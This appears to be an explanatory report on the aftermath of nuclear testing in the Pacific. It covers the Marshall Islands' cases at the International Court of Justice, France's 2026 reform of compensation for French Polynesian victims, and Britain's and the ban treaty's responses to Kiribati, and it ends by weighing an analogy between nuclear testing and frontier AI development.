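A note would almost certainly have satisfied the awareness test, and The Gambia's experience supports this conclusion. Bedjaoui thought a few lines to Britain opposing its nuclear policy would have been enough. Several judges in the majority made similar points. Bhandari said that notice would cure the defect, Owada that a new application might not meet the same objection, and Judge Gaja of Italy that disputes had "clearly arisen" by the time of the judgment.

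However, sending a note would have been risky, because Britain had reserved the right to change the terms of its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction with immediate effect. Once warned, it could have excluded nuclear disputes before the Marshall Islands reached the Court. Tomka mentioned this danger as a reason not to require notice. France had taken a similar precaution shortly before its first test at Moruroa. The Marshall Islands could have reduced the risk by sending the note only a few days before it sued, but then the majority might have said that Britain had no time to respond.

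Even if it had sent Britain a diplomatic note before suing, the Marshall Islands would probably have struggled to win a majority in the British case. Eight of the sixteen judges accepted that there was a dispute, but one of them, Tomka, would still have stopped the case because the other nuclear powers were not parties to it. That leaves seven votes, so a majority of nine would have required at least two of the judges who had voted for Britain to reject its remaining objections. Bhandari and Xue both took the problem of the absent states seriously, and Xue doubted that a worldwide failure to disarm could be split into disputes between pairs of states.

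### What the suits achieved

The Marshall Islands won no order against any of the nine states it sued, and no court decided whether they were breaking their duty to negotiate. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American campaign group whose president was one of the Marshall Islands' lawyers, had hoped the cases would hold all nine accountable. Six never had to answer the claims in The Hague, and the other three did not have to defend their conduct on the merits.

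The Marshall Islands did get a hearing for its argument that disarmament is a legal obligation, and several judges published opinions supporting it. The Brazilian judge, Antônio Cançado Trindade, concluded that all states have a duty to disarm under customary law, whether or not they have joined the NPT. Judge Patrick Robinson of Jamaica wrote that it was "as though the Court has written the Foreword in a book on its irrelevance". These opinions are not binding, but lawyers can cite them in later cases.

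Alvarez-Jimenez notes that soon after the judgment the UN General Assembly decided, over Britain's opposition, to hold negotiations in 2017 on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The suits may have added to the pressure for a ban, but they probably did not cause the decision. Non-nuclear states had begun building support for a ban, at meetings such as the one in Nayarit, before the Marshall Islands went to court, and they could negotiate a treaty among themselves without the nuclear powers' consent.

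## How did French Polynesia change France's compensation law?

French Polynesia changed the law mainly through its members of the French parliament. Until 2017 the state rejected almost every claim for illness caused by the nuclear tests, and even after that it could reject patients whose estimated radiation dose was low. On 1 December 2026 deputies abolished this dose requirement by 203 votes to none, with 99 abstentions, against the government's wishes. Polynesians hold only five of the 925 seats in parliament and could not have done this alone. They were helped by journalists, French veterans of the tests, and an inquiry that a small party group had the right to demand.

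### The Morin law and "negligible risk"

French governments maintained for decades that the tests had been clean, and officials sometimes put that impression ahead of people's safety. Buffet (2026) writes in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi visant à reconnaître les victimes*, a report to the French Senate, that from 1966 the authorities had stocks of iodine that could have protected people's thyroids, but withheld it from civilians for fear of arousing distrust. Disclose's *Toxic* reports that most of the military staff who carried out the atmospheric tests never learned what their dosimeters had measured.

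Veterans won the first change. In 2001 fifteen people founded the association Aven, which grew to about 5,000 members, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du médecin. After nine years of campaigning, they secured the law of 5 January 2010, known as the Morin law after the then defence minister. It covered the tests in both the Sahara and Polynesia.

A claimant had to have an illness on an official list and to have been in a specified area during a specified period. The state then presumed that the tests had caused the illness. CIVEN, a compensation committee made up largely of doctors, decided the claims. It could refuse a claim if it considered the risk from the tests "negligible", given the illness and the circumstances of exposure.

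CIVEN used this exception to refuse almost everyone. It calculated each claimant's probability of causation and treated anything below 1 per cent as negligible. Few islanders had received a high enough dose to reach that threshold. According to Buffet, the committee examined 1,216 files between 2010 and 2017 and accepted 31. In December 2013 Parliament extended the eligible area to the whole of French Polynesia, but it left the exception in place, so the change helped very few people.

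### The threshold of one millisievert

In February 2017 Parliament removed the exception. The overseas minister, Ericka Bareigts, acknowledged that "restrictive criteria" had led to rejections for too long, according to Le Quotidien du médecin's *Essais nucléaires en Polynésie*. That June the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, advised that if a claimant met the three conditions, CIVEN could now refuse the claim only by showing that the illness was caused entirely by something other than radiation from the tests, which nobody can show for most cancers.

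Five of CIVEN's eight members resigned in protest. On 14 May 2018 the committee decided to refuse anyone whose dose from the tests was below 1 mSv in every year, although no law then provided for this threshold. Parliament wrote it into the finance law for 2019, through identical amendments from the government and a centrist group in the Senate. Lana Tetuanui, a senator for French Polynesia, defended the amendment. In June 2020 Parliament made the restrictive criteria retroactive in a law about the Covid epidemic, according to Mediapart's *La France recule sur les indemnisations des victimes des essais nucléaires*.

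Formally, CIVEN had to establish that a claimant's dose was below 1 mSv, though press accounts often state that claimants had to prove a dose of 1 mSv. But CIVEN used tables from the atomic energy commission (CEA), which had developed and tested the bombs, and most Polynesians had never worn a dosimeter, so they had no readings with which to challenge the tables.

Most regulators assume that any dose of radiation adds risk in proportion to its size. Regulators did not intend the public limit of 1 mSv as a level below which radiation is harmless. Buffet reports that experts from CIVEN and from France's nuclear safety authority admitted that the limit was an administrative threshold. The safety authority also said that the uncertainty is too great to tell whether a person received slightly more or less than 1 mSv.

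### What the committee decided

| Period | Claims CIVEN accepted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2017 | 31 | Under 3% of files examined |
| May 2018 – March 2023 | 385 | 56% of those meeting the three conditions |
| 2024 | 169 | 41% of those meeting the three conditions |
| 2025 | 230 | 45% of those meeting the three conditions |

The figures for 2018 to 2023 come from a presentation in *Essais nucléaires français* by the committee's own staff (Roy-Geffroy, Peer and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 figures come from Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français*.

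Published success rates differ because they use different totals. Disclose gives a rejection rate of 70 per cent for 2024, when CIVEN made 575 decisions and recognised 169 victims. CIVEN's *Rapport d'activité 2024* (2025) gives a success rate of 41 per cent, because it leaves out claims that failed on place, time or illness. About 410 claims met those conditions, so CIVEN rejected roughly 240 people that year on the dose threshold alone.

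New claims also rose, by 72 per cent to 564 in 2023, according to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, and reached 794 in 2025. By the end of that year the state had paid 107.6 million euros. Buffet attributes this total to 1,538 successful claims, but the annual figures for such claims add up to only about 1,200.

### The press investigation and the inquiry

In March 2021 Disclose published an investigation with Princeton University researchers that included the high estimate of exposure by Philippe and colleagues. Visiting Tahiti that July, President Macron acknowledged that France owed the territory a debt but denied that the state had lied. After a commitment he made that year, Parliament gave the heirs of people who had died before 2019 three more years to claim, and later another three, according to a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale. The exposure threshold for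 compensation did not change.

Mereana Reid Arbelot entered the National Assembly in 2023 as the substitute for Moetai Brotherson, a Polynesian deputy. That October she arranged a screening of a documentary about the tests. She told Tahiti Infos that many deputies and staff admitted they knew nothing about the subject (*Mereana Reid-Arbelot : “L’histoire nucléaire est une histoire commune”*, 2025). She sat with a small left-wing group. The Assembly's rules let each opposition or minority group obtain one inquiry a year without winning a vote, and her group used its inquiry to examine the nuclear tests.

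The inquiry stopped when President Macron dissolved the Assembly in June 2024. Reid Arbelot won re-election, her group requested the inquiry again, and hearings resumed in January 2025, chaired by Didier Le Gac, a deputy from Macron's party. An inquiry can summon witnesses and question them under oath. A CEA official conceded that the 1974 Centaure test had been a failure in its effect on people. According to Disclose, the CEA had deleted data on the fallout over Tahiti as recently as the early 2000s.

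The hearings also drew attention to a monitoring commission that was supposed to meet twice a year and advise on the list of illnesses. After February 2021 it did not meet again until 1 April 2025, while the inquiry was under way, when it began discussing heart disease and cancers of the pancreas and pharynx.

All 11 political groups approved the inquiry's report, published on 10 June 2025. It called on Parliament to replace the dose threshold with a presumption of exposure, and also called for a sincere request for pardon. Reid Arbelot wanted to put the request in an organic law, which ranks above ordinary laws, because a law outlasts a president's time in office.

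### The old and new tests

Le Gac and Reid Arbelot introduced their bill on 2 December 2025. Both chambers passed it unanimously, but the Senate amended it, and in December 2026 the deputies adopted the Senate's version unchanged. The conditions below therefore come from the Senate's text.

| | Law of 2010 | Rules from 2019 | Reform of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence, July 1966 – 1974 | Moruroa, Fangataufa, parts of Hao and a listed sector; parts of Tahiti from 19 July 1974 | Any stay in French Polynesia | At least six months in French Polynesia |
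| Presence, 1975–1998 | Moruroa, Fangataufa and parts of Hao | Any stay in French Polynesia | Moruroa, Fangataufa and areas under state health monitoring for the tests |
| Illness | 18 on the list | 23 on the list by 2023 | On a list that a French–Polynesian commission proposes |
| Presumption | The tests caused the illness | The tests caused the illness | The tests exposed the person to radiation |
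| Grounds for rebutting it | "Negligible" risk | Less than 1 mSv a year | None |
| Relatives | Heirs can claim what the patient could have claimed | The same | They can also claim for their own losses |

Hina, an invented claimant, was born in 1950, has always lived in Papeete and developed breast cancer in 2015. Under the 2010 law, CIVEN would almost certainly have called her risk negligible. Under the rules from 2019, it would have looked up her dose. The CEA estimates that an adult in Papeete received 0.45 mSv from Centaure, the test whose cloud crossed Tahiti. CIVEN would have refused her claim unless other fallout in the same year had more than doubled this dose. Her claim would also have failed under the higher estimate by Philippe and colleagues, 0.94 mSv.

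Suppose Hina has a daughter, born in 1972, with the same illness. The CEA's estimate for a small child in Papeete is 1.19 mSv, so under the rule the daughter would have qualified and Hina would not, even though they had lived in the same house and breathed the same air.

Under the reform, both women qualify without a dose calculation. If CIVEN had already refused Hina, she could apply again within six years of the law's promulgation, and the committee would have six months to decide. She might receive about 65,000 euros, the average in 2024. Her husband could claim for income he lost while caring for her. If the daughter had been born in 1975, she could still have claimed, provided Hina was pregnant with her in Polynesia before the end of 1974.

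The reform is stricter than the old rules in two ways. Someone who moved to Papeete in 1975 can no longer apply, though such a claim would probably have failed under the old rules because the atmospheric tests had ended. The second change, the six-month rule, matters more. Buffet proposed it to exclude tourists, although CIVEN had never examined a tourist's file. Le Gac pointed out that it could also exclude servicemen who came for a single test series. A sailor who spent only four months at Moruroa during the atmospheric tests of 1970 cannot qualify, though he may well have received more radiation than one who spent a month there in 1980, when the tests were underground. The later sailor can qualify because the text sets no minimum stay on the test atolls after 1974.

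Deputies completed the last parliamentary stage on 1 December 2026, but the law was not yet in force. The Assemblée nationale's legislative file, *Reconnaître les victimes de l'exposition aux essais nucléaires français* (2025), listed no promulgation that day. The president normally has fifteen days to promulgate a law, unless someone refers it to the Constitutional Council.

### The government's objections

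The government supported the bill until 25 November 2026, six days before the final vote. Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, then told a committee that the bill "abolishes any link" between an illness and real exposure to fallout, according to Algérie360's *Essais nucléaires en Algérie*. She wanted to let CIVEN contest exposure again, limit the presumption to places with "significant fallout", and restrict the payments made to relatives.

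Some people would qualify with very little exposure. Someone who lived in Tahiti only in 1969, when France carried out no tests, could have been exposed only to radioactive material left by earlier explosions. In January, the Conseil d'État had said that an irrebuttable presumption amounts to accepting the state's responsibility for every listed cancer among the people covered, even though avoidable risks such as smoking, alcohol and diet account for about 41 per cent of cancers. It still found no legal obstacle, because only the state could carry out nuclear tests and Parliament has wide freedom to compensate people for a risk that the state created.

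Vautrin's objection applies almost as strongly to the rules she was defending. If risk rises in proportion to dose, the chance that 1 mSv caused a given patient's cancer is only about 0.06 per cent. CIVEN was already paying people whose cancers almost certainly had another cause, and refusing others whose cancers were nearly as likely to have come from radiation. A limit based on "significant fallout" would also have revived the argument over maps and measurements that the state had produced.

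Reid Arbelot defended the bill on a different principle, arguing that the state knowingly took risks with the population and that "when these risks materialise, the State must pay" (Tahiti Infos, *Les députés adoptent en commission une refonte du régime d'indemnisation des victimes*, 2026). On this view, the state owes compensation for the risk, and the illness determines only who receives it. The bill's sponsors modelled the scheme on France's fund for asbestos victims.

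The government also objected to the cost, which it put at 2.3 billion euros over ten years. It called this a minimum because it had counted only one child per family. Le Gac and Reid Arbelot replied that the figure was a maximum and would take 15 to 20 years to reach, according to Boursorama.

Buffet's figures may explain the government's estimate of 2.3 billion euros. He allows 70,000 euros for each patient, 35,000 for relatives and 70,000 for medical care, or 175,000 in all. The Polynesian health insurance fund has counted between 13,000 and 15,000 people with a listed illness since 1985, and paying for 13,000 of them would cost about 2.3 billion. The estimate is plausible if nearly everyone claims, but CIVEN could not pay them all within ten years, because 13,000 files would take more than 22 years at its present rate of 575 decisions a year.

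Buffet's own estimate was about 346 million euros for past cases, including 1,056 files that CIVEN had rejected, and 105 to 175 million a year after that. The total over ten years would be 1.4 to 2.1 billion, so the two sides were closer on cost than the debate suggested.

### How five seats were enough

The government lost partly because it changed its mind late. Any amendment would have sent the bill back to the Senate, and the bill's sponsors feared that Parliament would then run out of time before the 2027 presidential election. Vautrin promised time for a new reading, but the deputies did not trust the promise. The government could have tried to force a single vote on its own version, a procedure called the *vote bloqué*. The Assembly's president, Yaël Braun-Pivet, publicly warned against this, according to LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026).

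The Polynesian members also sat in different groups, which gave them influence beyond their own votes. Moerani Frébault belonged to the president's party and Tetuanui to the Senate's centrists. Nicole Sanquer, the third Polynesian deputy, asked her group to vote against the government's amendments, and the whole group did, according to Tahiti Infos (2026). Most abstentions came from the far-right National Rally, which had wanted a narrower area. Brotherson, by then president of French Polynesia, said his movement would not support anyone who had abstained or voted against the bill.

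Having seats in parliament did not guarantee this result. Polynesians elected members throughout the testing, yet France had no compensation law until fourteen years after it ended, and one of the Polynesian members defended the dose threshold in 2018. The veterans gave the issue supporters in mainland France. Le Gac represents Finistère, which contains the naval port of Brest, and this probably helps explain his interest. Aven has its own representative who deals with CIVEN. Aven's members and former site workers received most of the early attention, so in 2014 Polynesians founded Association 193, named after the number of tests, to help civilians file claims, as its leaders told the Assemblée nationale.

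The territory's autonomy statute gave it another way to press its case, because French Polynesia runs its own health insurance and its fund had paid for the patients' treatment. In Tahiti Infos' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Arbelot pour faciliter l'indemnisation des victimes* (2026), Frébault put the cost at nearly a billion euros, borne by 280,000 people. In a 2016 case involving the fund, the Conseil d'État held that the Morin law rested on national solidarity rather than on the state's liability. The reform requires the state to reimburse the fund after an assessment that may take two years. It also makes the territory's president co-chair of the monitoring commission.

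The independence movement also took the tests to international bodies. It secured French Polynesia's return to the UN decolonisation list in 2013. In 2018 its leader, Oscar Temaru, announced a complaint against France's living presidents at the International Criminal Court, which cannot try crimes committed before July 2002. These steps could not oblige France to pay compensation, but they gave politicians who wanted the territory to remain French an argument to use in Paris. In January 2025 Senator Teva Rohfritsch warned the Senate that failing to treat victims fairly was strengthening the independence movement, according to TNTV's *Nucléaire*. He was asking for heirs to have more time to file claims, and Parliament granted it.

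The law left out some of what the Polynesians or their allies wanted. It contains no request for pardon. The Senate deleted an article that would have centrally coordinated the scattered archives on the tests, and the deputies accepted the deletion because restoring the article would have delayed the bill. Dominique Voynet, a Green deputy, complained that the text dealt with people's bodies but not with contaminated places.

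Algerians, who have had no seats in the French parliament since independence, gained less from the same reform. It removes the dose threshold for them too but leaves the eligible places in the Sahara unchanged, including a vaguely defined zone around the test sites. In January deputies added a requirement for a government report on the tests in Algeria, but the Senate removed that requirement as well.

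## What have Britain and the nuclear ban treaty offered the people of Kiribati?

Britain has paid the people of Kiribati no compensation for the nuclear tests. It cleared military waste from Kiritimati about half a century later, and in November 2026 it announced an inquiry that has so far been about servicemen and their families. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, promises help to people harmed by nuclear testing, but it makes their own governments chiefly responsible for providing it. Kiribati and Kazakhstan want other countries to share the cost through an international trust fund. The fund did not exist when the treaty's members met to review the treaty at the end of November 2026.

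### On the island during the tests

The estimates of 250 and 500 islanders on Kiritimati may describe different years. The historian Christopher Hill's article in The Conversation, *Our nuclear childhood*, gives 250 for May 1957, five years before the American tests. Diplomats from Kazakhstan and Kiribati give 500 in the United Nations' *Report of the Co-Chairs of the informal working group on victim assistance* (2025). Their count of 33 tests at Kiritimati seems to include the three at Malden.

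According to the co-chairs, the islanders had little protection and too little warning. They received tarpaulins to shelter under, but most lifted them because they did not know the danger. A tarpaulin might have kept off heat and falling dust, but it could not protect them from radioactive material in food and water.

The servicemen were not much better protected. Shute's *British army’s atomic bomb guinea pigs still fighting for justice* describes how John Morris, an 18-year-old conscript, watched an explosion from 20 miles away with about 1,000 other men. Most wore shorts, and they had army sunglasses and a cloth to hold over their eyes. They were ordered to sit with their backs to the blast.

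Hill interviewed two sisters, Teeua Tekonau and Teraabo Pollard, who were eight and four when the testing ended. Both recalled the explosions with enthusiasm. Children that young could not have known whether fallout was landing on them, so their memories are weak evidence of whether they were exposed.

Kiribati has little medical evidence to support a claim. In the co-chairs' report, Kazakhstan could cite studies that found more disease in people exposed to fallout from the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk than in control groups, even 40 to 48 years later. For Kiritimati, the report relies on accounts of cancer and birth defects and on an informal survey that asked 20 residents what help they needed.

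Better evidence may be in British archives. Hill and Hogg report that recently released files contain evidence of fallout in the island's sediment and rainwater and of raised radioactivity in its clams. The database that holds these files also has information about the medical monitoring of Indigenous people as well as servicemen. If it includes measurements of individual islanders, they could matter more to a future claim than anything Kiribati can now collect itself.

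### What the testing states have paid for

Between 2004 and 2008 the British Ministry of Defence removed old vehicles, fuel drums and other military waste from Kiritimati. The cleanup was useful to residents, but it mostly removed ordinary rubbish and did nothing for anyone who was ill. Britain has no dedicated compensation programme even for its own test veterans, according to WSOC-TV's *UK veterans win 40-year battle for inquiry into Cold War nuclear tests*.

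The United States carried out most of the tests at Kiritimati, but its compensation law leaves out the islanders, as it does the Marshallese.

Britain awards a medal to British and foreign personnel who contributed directly to the tests, and nearly 5,000 veterans and next of kin had received one by November 2024, according to the UK government's *More British veterans to receive medal commemorating their nuclear service*. Gilbertese labourers who worked for the military seem to qualify, but not people who only lived on the island.

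### Independence without a settlement

Kiribati became independent in July 1979 without any agreement about the tests. That September it signed a treaty of friendship with the United States. Under the treaty, the United States gave up its old claims to Kiritimati and other islands and obtained a say over their military use by other countries. The treaty did not compensate anyone for the 1962 explosions.

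The Marshall Islands had a much stronger bargaining position than Kiribati when it negotiated its independence. Thousands of Marshallese were suing the United States, which wanted to end the lawsuits and keep its missile range. No islanders were suing Britain, and Britain needed nothing comparable from Kiribati. Kiribati therefore received no fund, though it also never signed away its people's claims.

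Kiribati has had no obvious court for its claims over nuclear testing, because it cannot sue Britain or the United States at the International Court of Justice without their consent. Individual islanders could try the English courts, where British veterans have spent decades trying to bring their own claims.

### The veterans' defeat of 2012

About 1,000 veterans and relatives, including New Zealanders and Fijians, sued the Ministry of Defence for negligence. In March 2012 the UK Supreme Court ruled against them by four votes to three. The Week's *Last hopes for justice for UK's nuclear test veterans* says they lost because too much time had passed and it was difficult to link the men's illnesses to radiation.

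English law normally gives an injured person three years to sue. The period can start after the injury, on the day the person knew, or should have known, that the injury was serious and that the defendant's conduct might have caused it. A judge can also waive the limit if that would be fair.

The veterans had begun suing in 2004, but argued that they had no proper scientific evidence until 2007. That year, researchers in New Zealand reported more chromosome damage in sailors who had been at the British tests than in a comparison group. The majority held that a claimant "knows" enough once he has a reasonable belief firm enough to justify investigating a claim. A man who had already sued could hardly say he lacked such a belief. The three dissenting judges thought a belief without scientific support was not yet knowledge.

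The majority then refused to waive the limit because it thought the veterans had no real prospect of proving that radiation had made them ill. By stressing how recently the evidence had appeared, the veterans made their case on causation look weaker.

An islander would probably face both difficulties. A colonial subject can sometimes overcome the time limit. In October 2012 the High Court allowed three elderly Kenyans to sue over torture under British rule in the 1950s, partly because enough official records had survived for a fair trial. Britain settled the following year, paying 19.9 million pounds in compensation and costs for 5,228 people. But the government accepted that the three had been tortured, and linking their injuries to the torture didn't require statistics. A cancer patient from Kiritimati would have to prove that radiation caused the illness, and judging by the instrument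 readings published so far, the doses were probably too low for that.

Veterans had also complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Britain was withholding records. In 1998 the court accepted that a government which exposes people to a hazardous activity must give them an effective way to obtain the relevant information. But it ruled for Britain by a narrow majority, because the men had not used a procedure for requesting documents in their war pension appeals. Islanders could not have used that procedure because they had no war pensions.

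Since 2012 the veterans have concentrated on the records. *Criminal sanctions could be brought over harm suffered by nuclear test veterans* (James, 2024) reports that in March 2024 they threatened legal action unless the ministry agreed to a special tribunal. They alleged that officials had reclassified the results of blood and urine tests as "scientific data" and made them inaccessible at the Atomic Weapons Establishment. The ministry denied withholding anything. In 2019, while in opposition, Labour promised 50,000 pounds to each surviving veteran, but it left the promise out of its 2024 manifesto.

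### The panel under Bishop Jones

On 24 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an independent panel under James Jones, a former Bishop of Liverpool. Jones had led the inquiry into the Hillsborough disaster of 1989, a crush at a football stadium that killed 97 people. His findings in 2012 exposed false police accounts and led to new inquests. Like that inquiry, the new panel will oversee the release of documents and report on them.

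10 Downing Street's *Nuclear test veterans and their families have waited too long* includes two arrangements that veterans had particular reason to welcome. The prime minister's department will sponsor the panel rather than the Ministry of Defence, and a bill before Parliament would place officials under a legal duty of candour towards it. As a non-statutory inquiry, the panel cannot compel anyone to give evidence, so until the bill passes, it depends on Burnham's instruction that officials act in the spirit of that duty. The panel aims to publish an interim report by 3 October 2027, the 75th anniversary of Britain's first test.

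The government has not yet decided whether the panel will examine what happened to the islanders. Burnham (2026), in *PM statement on Nuclear Test Veterans*, told the House of Commons that the terms of reference would be ready by January, after a "listening exercise" for veterans, descendants and their families. He expected the terms to cover the conditions servicemen had experienced. The Downing Street announcement does not mention islanders, and the panel is called the Nuclear Test Veterans Independent Panel. An inquiry limited to servicemen could still help Kiribati, because a record of fallout on a military camp is also evidence about the village on the same island. But unless the terms name the islanders, the panel will not have to look for their medical files or ask them what they remember.

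Burnham also told the Commons it was "a fact" that the men had suffered cancers far above the expected rate and had passed health problems to their descendants, but the evidence is less certain. The Week reports that a 2003 study commissioned by the ministry found the men's overall cancer rate was similar to the general population's, with only a slight increase in the risk of leukaemia. An average over so many men could hide much greater harm to a few who flew through the clouds or stood in contaminated rain. However, studies of children born to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have not found clear inherited effects. The panel will have to examine both of Burnham's claims.

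The government has not promised any money either. LBC's *Panel on nuclear weapons testing will establish truth, Andy Burnham insists* reports that the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, would not say in advance whether the panel would lead to an apology or compensation. If Jones found that officials had deliberately hidden relevant facts, claimants might be able to contest the time limit again, because English law can start the three years later in such cases. They would still have to prove causation.

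### Fiji pays its own veterans

In 2015, Fiji's government decided not to wait for Britain and gave 9,855 Fijian dollars, then a little under 5,000 US dollars, to each of the 24 surviving Fijian servicemen it had identified from the tests. Fiji's defence minister, Pio Tikoduadua, described the payment as a small allowance on top of the monthly payments that veterans already received, according to the Fiji Sun's *Tikoduadua calls on nuclear test nations to help fund veterans' care* (2026). He said the survivors needed more help and called on the countries responsible for the tests to contribute.

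The payment was small, but the men received it without having to prove a radiation dose or win a lawsuit. A former colony was also paying for harm its people might have suffered while serving the colonial power. The ban treaty works in much the same way.

### Who must help under the ban treaty

A UN conference adopted the treaty in July 2017. It bans nuclear weapons and requires help for people and places they have already harmed. Articles 6 and 7 set out who must do what.

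| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | Effect for Kiritimati |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(1) | A member with victims under its jurisdiction | Medical care, rehabilitation, psychological support, and social and economic inclusion | Kiribati must provide these |
| Article 6(2) | A member with contaminated land | Steps towards cleaning it up | Kiribati must take them |
| Article 7(3) and (4) | Every member "in a position to do so" | Technical, material and financial help for affected members, and assistance for victims | Kiribati can ask, but no member owes a fixed amount |
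| Article 7(6) | A member that has used or tested nuclear weapons | Adequate assistance to affected members | None unless Britain or the United States joins |

The treaty had 75 members by the end of November 2026, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to Islands Business' *Nuclear ban treaty review opens amid rising global threats*. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined. Britain, France and the United States declared on the day of its adoption that they never intended to join it.

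An obvious objection to the treaty is that it makes the victims' own governments pay. Kiribati, which the UN classes as a least developed country, did not choose the tests and was not a state when they took place. Yet by joining the treaty, it accepted a legal duty to treat the people the tests harmed. Britain, which chose to test there, has no duty under the treaty.

Supporters can answer that Article 6 expressly leaves other states' obligations untouched, so Kiribati has not released Britain or the United States from any of theirs. The treaty also follows the approach of the conventions on landmines and cluster munitions, which require the country where survivors live to look after them because it runs the hospitals and is responsible for everyone on its territory. Survivors can then receive care even if the country that laid the mines denies responsibility or no longer exists.

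This is a good answer to the claim that the treaty frees the testing states of responsibility, but it is less helpful on the question of money. The article preserves whatever Britain already owed, but Kiribati has no court where it can establish that Britain owed anything. The duty in Article 7(6) would be valuable if it applied to Britain, but a state can avoid it by not joining the treaty. For now, Kiribati has to depend on other members, most of which had no part in the tests.

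### The trust fund

Kiribati has led the work on Articles 6 and 7 with Kazakhstan, where a distant government also tested nuclear weapons. Their main proposal is a trust fund that would collect voluntary contributions and pay for projects in affected countries.

The treaty's members have been slow to set up such a fund. In 2022 they agreed to discuss whether it was feasible. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Positive Obligations of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports that at the members' second meeting, in 2023, Kiribati's ambassador, Teburoro Tito, wanted the fund in place by the third. The co-chairs circulated draft rules in August 2024, but at the third meeting, in March 2025, members only asked them for another report, aiming to establish the fund at the review conference in late 2026.

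The members disagreed about how far affected communities and campaign groups should take part in running the fund, and about whether to accept money from states outside the treaty. The second issue matters especially to Kiribati, because Britain and the United States could contribute only if the rules allowed it. The co-chairs argue that contributing would draw outside states closer to the treaty, and say that some have already shown interest. But a testing state might make a modest donation and present it as the end of the matter, as the United States has done with larger sums in the Marshall Islands.

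Britain has shown little sign of wanting to contribute. In 2023 Kiribati and Kazakhstan proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on helping victims of nuclear testing, and only Britain, France, Russia and North Korea voted against it.

Atwood and Delaflora Cassol (2026), in *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, set out three ways for the members to proceed:

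- The UN's disarmament office could run the fund. It already has the financial systems, but it would have the final say over projects, and states outside the treaty could contribute.
- The members could run the fund themselves and decide who may give, apply and vote. They would have to build and pay for the administration.
- They could adopt a timetable, collect better information about needs and possible donors, and decide at their fourth meeting, perhaps with a temporary fund in the meantime.

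The report also examines four existing funds, whose largest grants, from 60,000 to 250,000 dollars, give an idea of the likely scale. Even 250,000 dollars would come to only 500 dollars for each of the 500 islanders in the co-chairs' report, without counting their descendants. Grants of this size could pay for a survey of contamination on Kiritimati, some medical equipment or a visiting specialist. They could not replace compensation, and the fund's planners do not intend them to.

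An international meeting in September 2026 drew more attention to victim assistance and clean-up. *Nuclear Victims’ Experiences Must Be at the Heart of Global Efforts* (Hossain, 2026) pictures one of the survivors' representatives, Oemwa Johnston, from the fourth generation of an affected Kiribati family. In late October, officials and veterans' families from the Pacific met in Fiji for three days to discuss how to carry out Articles 6 and 7 of the ban treaty.

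The review conference ran in New York from 30 November to 4 December. VietnamPlus's *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that members broadly agreed on the need to support victims and repair environmental damage. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference* reports that Kazakhstan's delegation said it and Kiribati were still working to establish the fund. Press coverage during the conference mentioned no decision to create the fund and no pledge of money from any government.

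## How far does the comparison with AI development hold?

The comparison holds best on consent. People outside the few countries that build the most advanced AI have very little say over it, although its builders describe the danger as global. The comparison is weaker on harm, because fallout landed on the islanders, whereas an AI catastrophe has not happened and well-informed people disagree widely about how likely one is. The comparison gives people outside those countries a better case for information and a say beforehand than for compensation, which would be worthless after the worst kind of disaster.

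A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The disasters people fear include a system escaping human control and a user making a biological weapon with AI's help.

### The argument in steps

1. The testing powers exposed people who had no say to a risk, for the sake of the powers' own security.
2. This wronged those people, whether or not they later fell ill.
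3. Countries that develop frontier AI for national advantage do the same to people outside their borders.
4. Those people therefore have claims of the same kind as the exposed peoples of the Pacific.

No published version of the whole argument has been found, so the four steps are a reconstruction. Some writers come close to parts of it. Nielsen, a former quantum computing researcher, begins his essay *Which Future?* (2026) with Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 Mt and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one of its two forms of lithium would stay inert. Nielsen takes this as a warning about dangers that scientists fail to foresee, and does not discuss whether the islanders had agreed to the test. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews many other comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. Those about international security concern arms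 races, stability between rival powers, and control over essential materials or computing power.

An internet forum post, *The perpetual technological cage*, is closer to the claim about national advantage. Its author objects that all humanity would share the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while the benefits would go mainly to the United States or China. An opinion piece in Common Dreams calls the Global South an "unintended testing ground", but it is referring to military AI such as armed drones, which already kill people there. Brookings' *AI infrastructure's environmental costs clash with Pacific Island nations' needs* discusses the islands themselves, but the harm it describes is AI's use of water and other resources, and it calls for "deep scrutiny" of the AI safety movement's claims. Pacific islanders may therefore have more pressing complaints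 about AI than the one attributed to them in this argument.

### Can a risk wrong someone it never harms?

Fallout probably caused fewer than one in a hundred cancers in the southern Marshall Islands, so most people there never fell ill from it. If the tests wronged these people too, it must be for some reason other than making them ill. Philosophers call a risk that never results in harm a pure risk, and they disagree about what makes imposing one wrong.

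One answer is that the risk is itself a harm. The philosopher John Oberdiek holds that it can take away safe options, which people need to plan their lives. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* disputes this because Oberdiek judges a risk by the evidence available to a reasonable person. An option can look dangerous by that standard and still be safe, so it is hard to say what the person has lost. Maheshwari (2021) also doubts that a pure risk in itself makes someone's life worse, but accepts that it can harm people through its consequences, such as distress.

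Even on this narrower view, the islanders have a strong case. The people of Rongelap left their atoll in 1985 because they feared it was contaminated, and the Bikinians lost their land before the first explosion. Few people have suffered anything comparable from worrying about AI. In an August 2026 survey reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), 44 per cent of Australians regarded AI as a risk, but this result does not show that AI distresses them.

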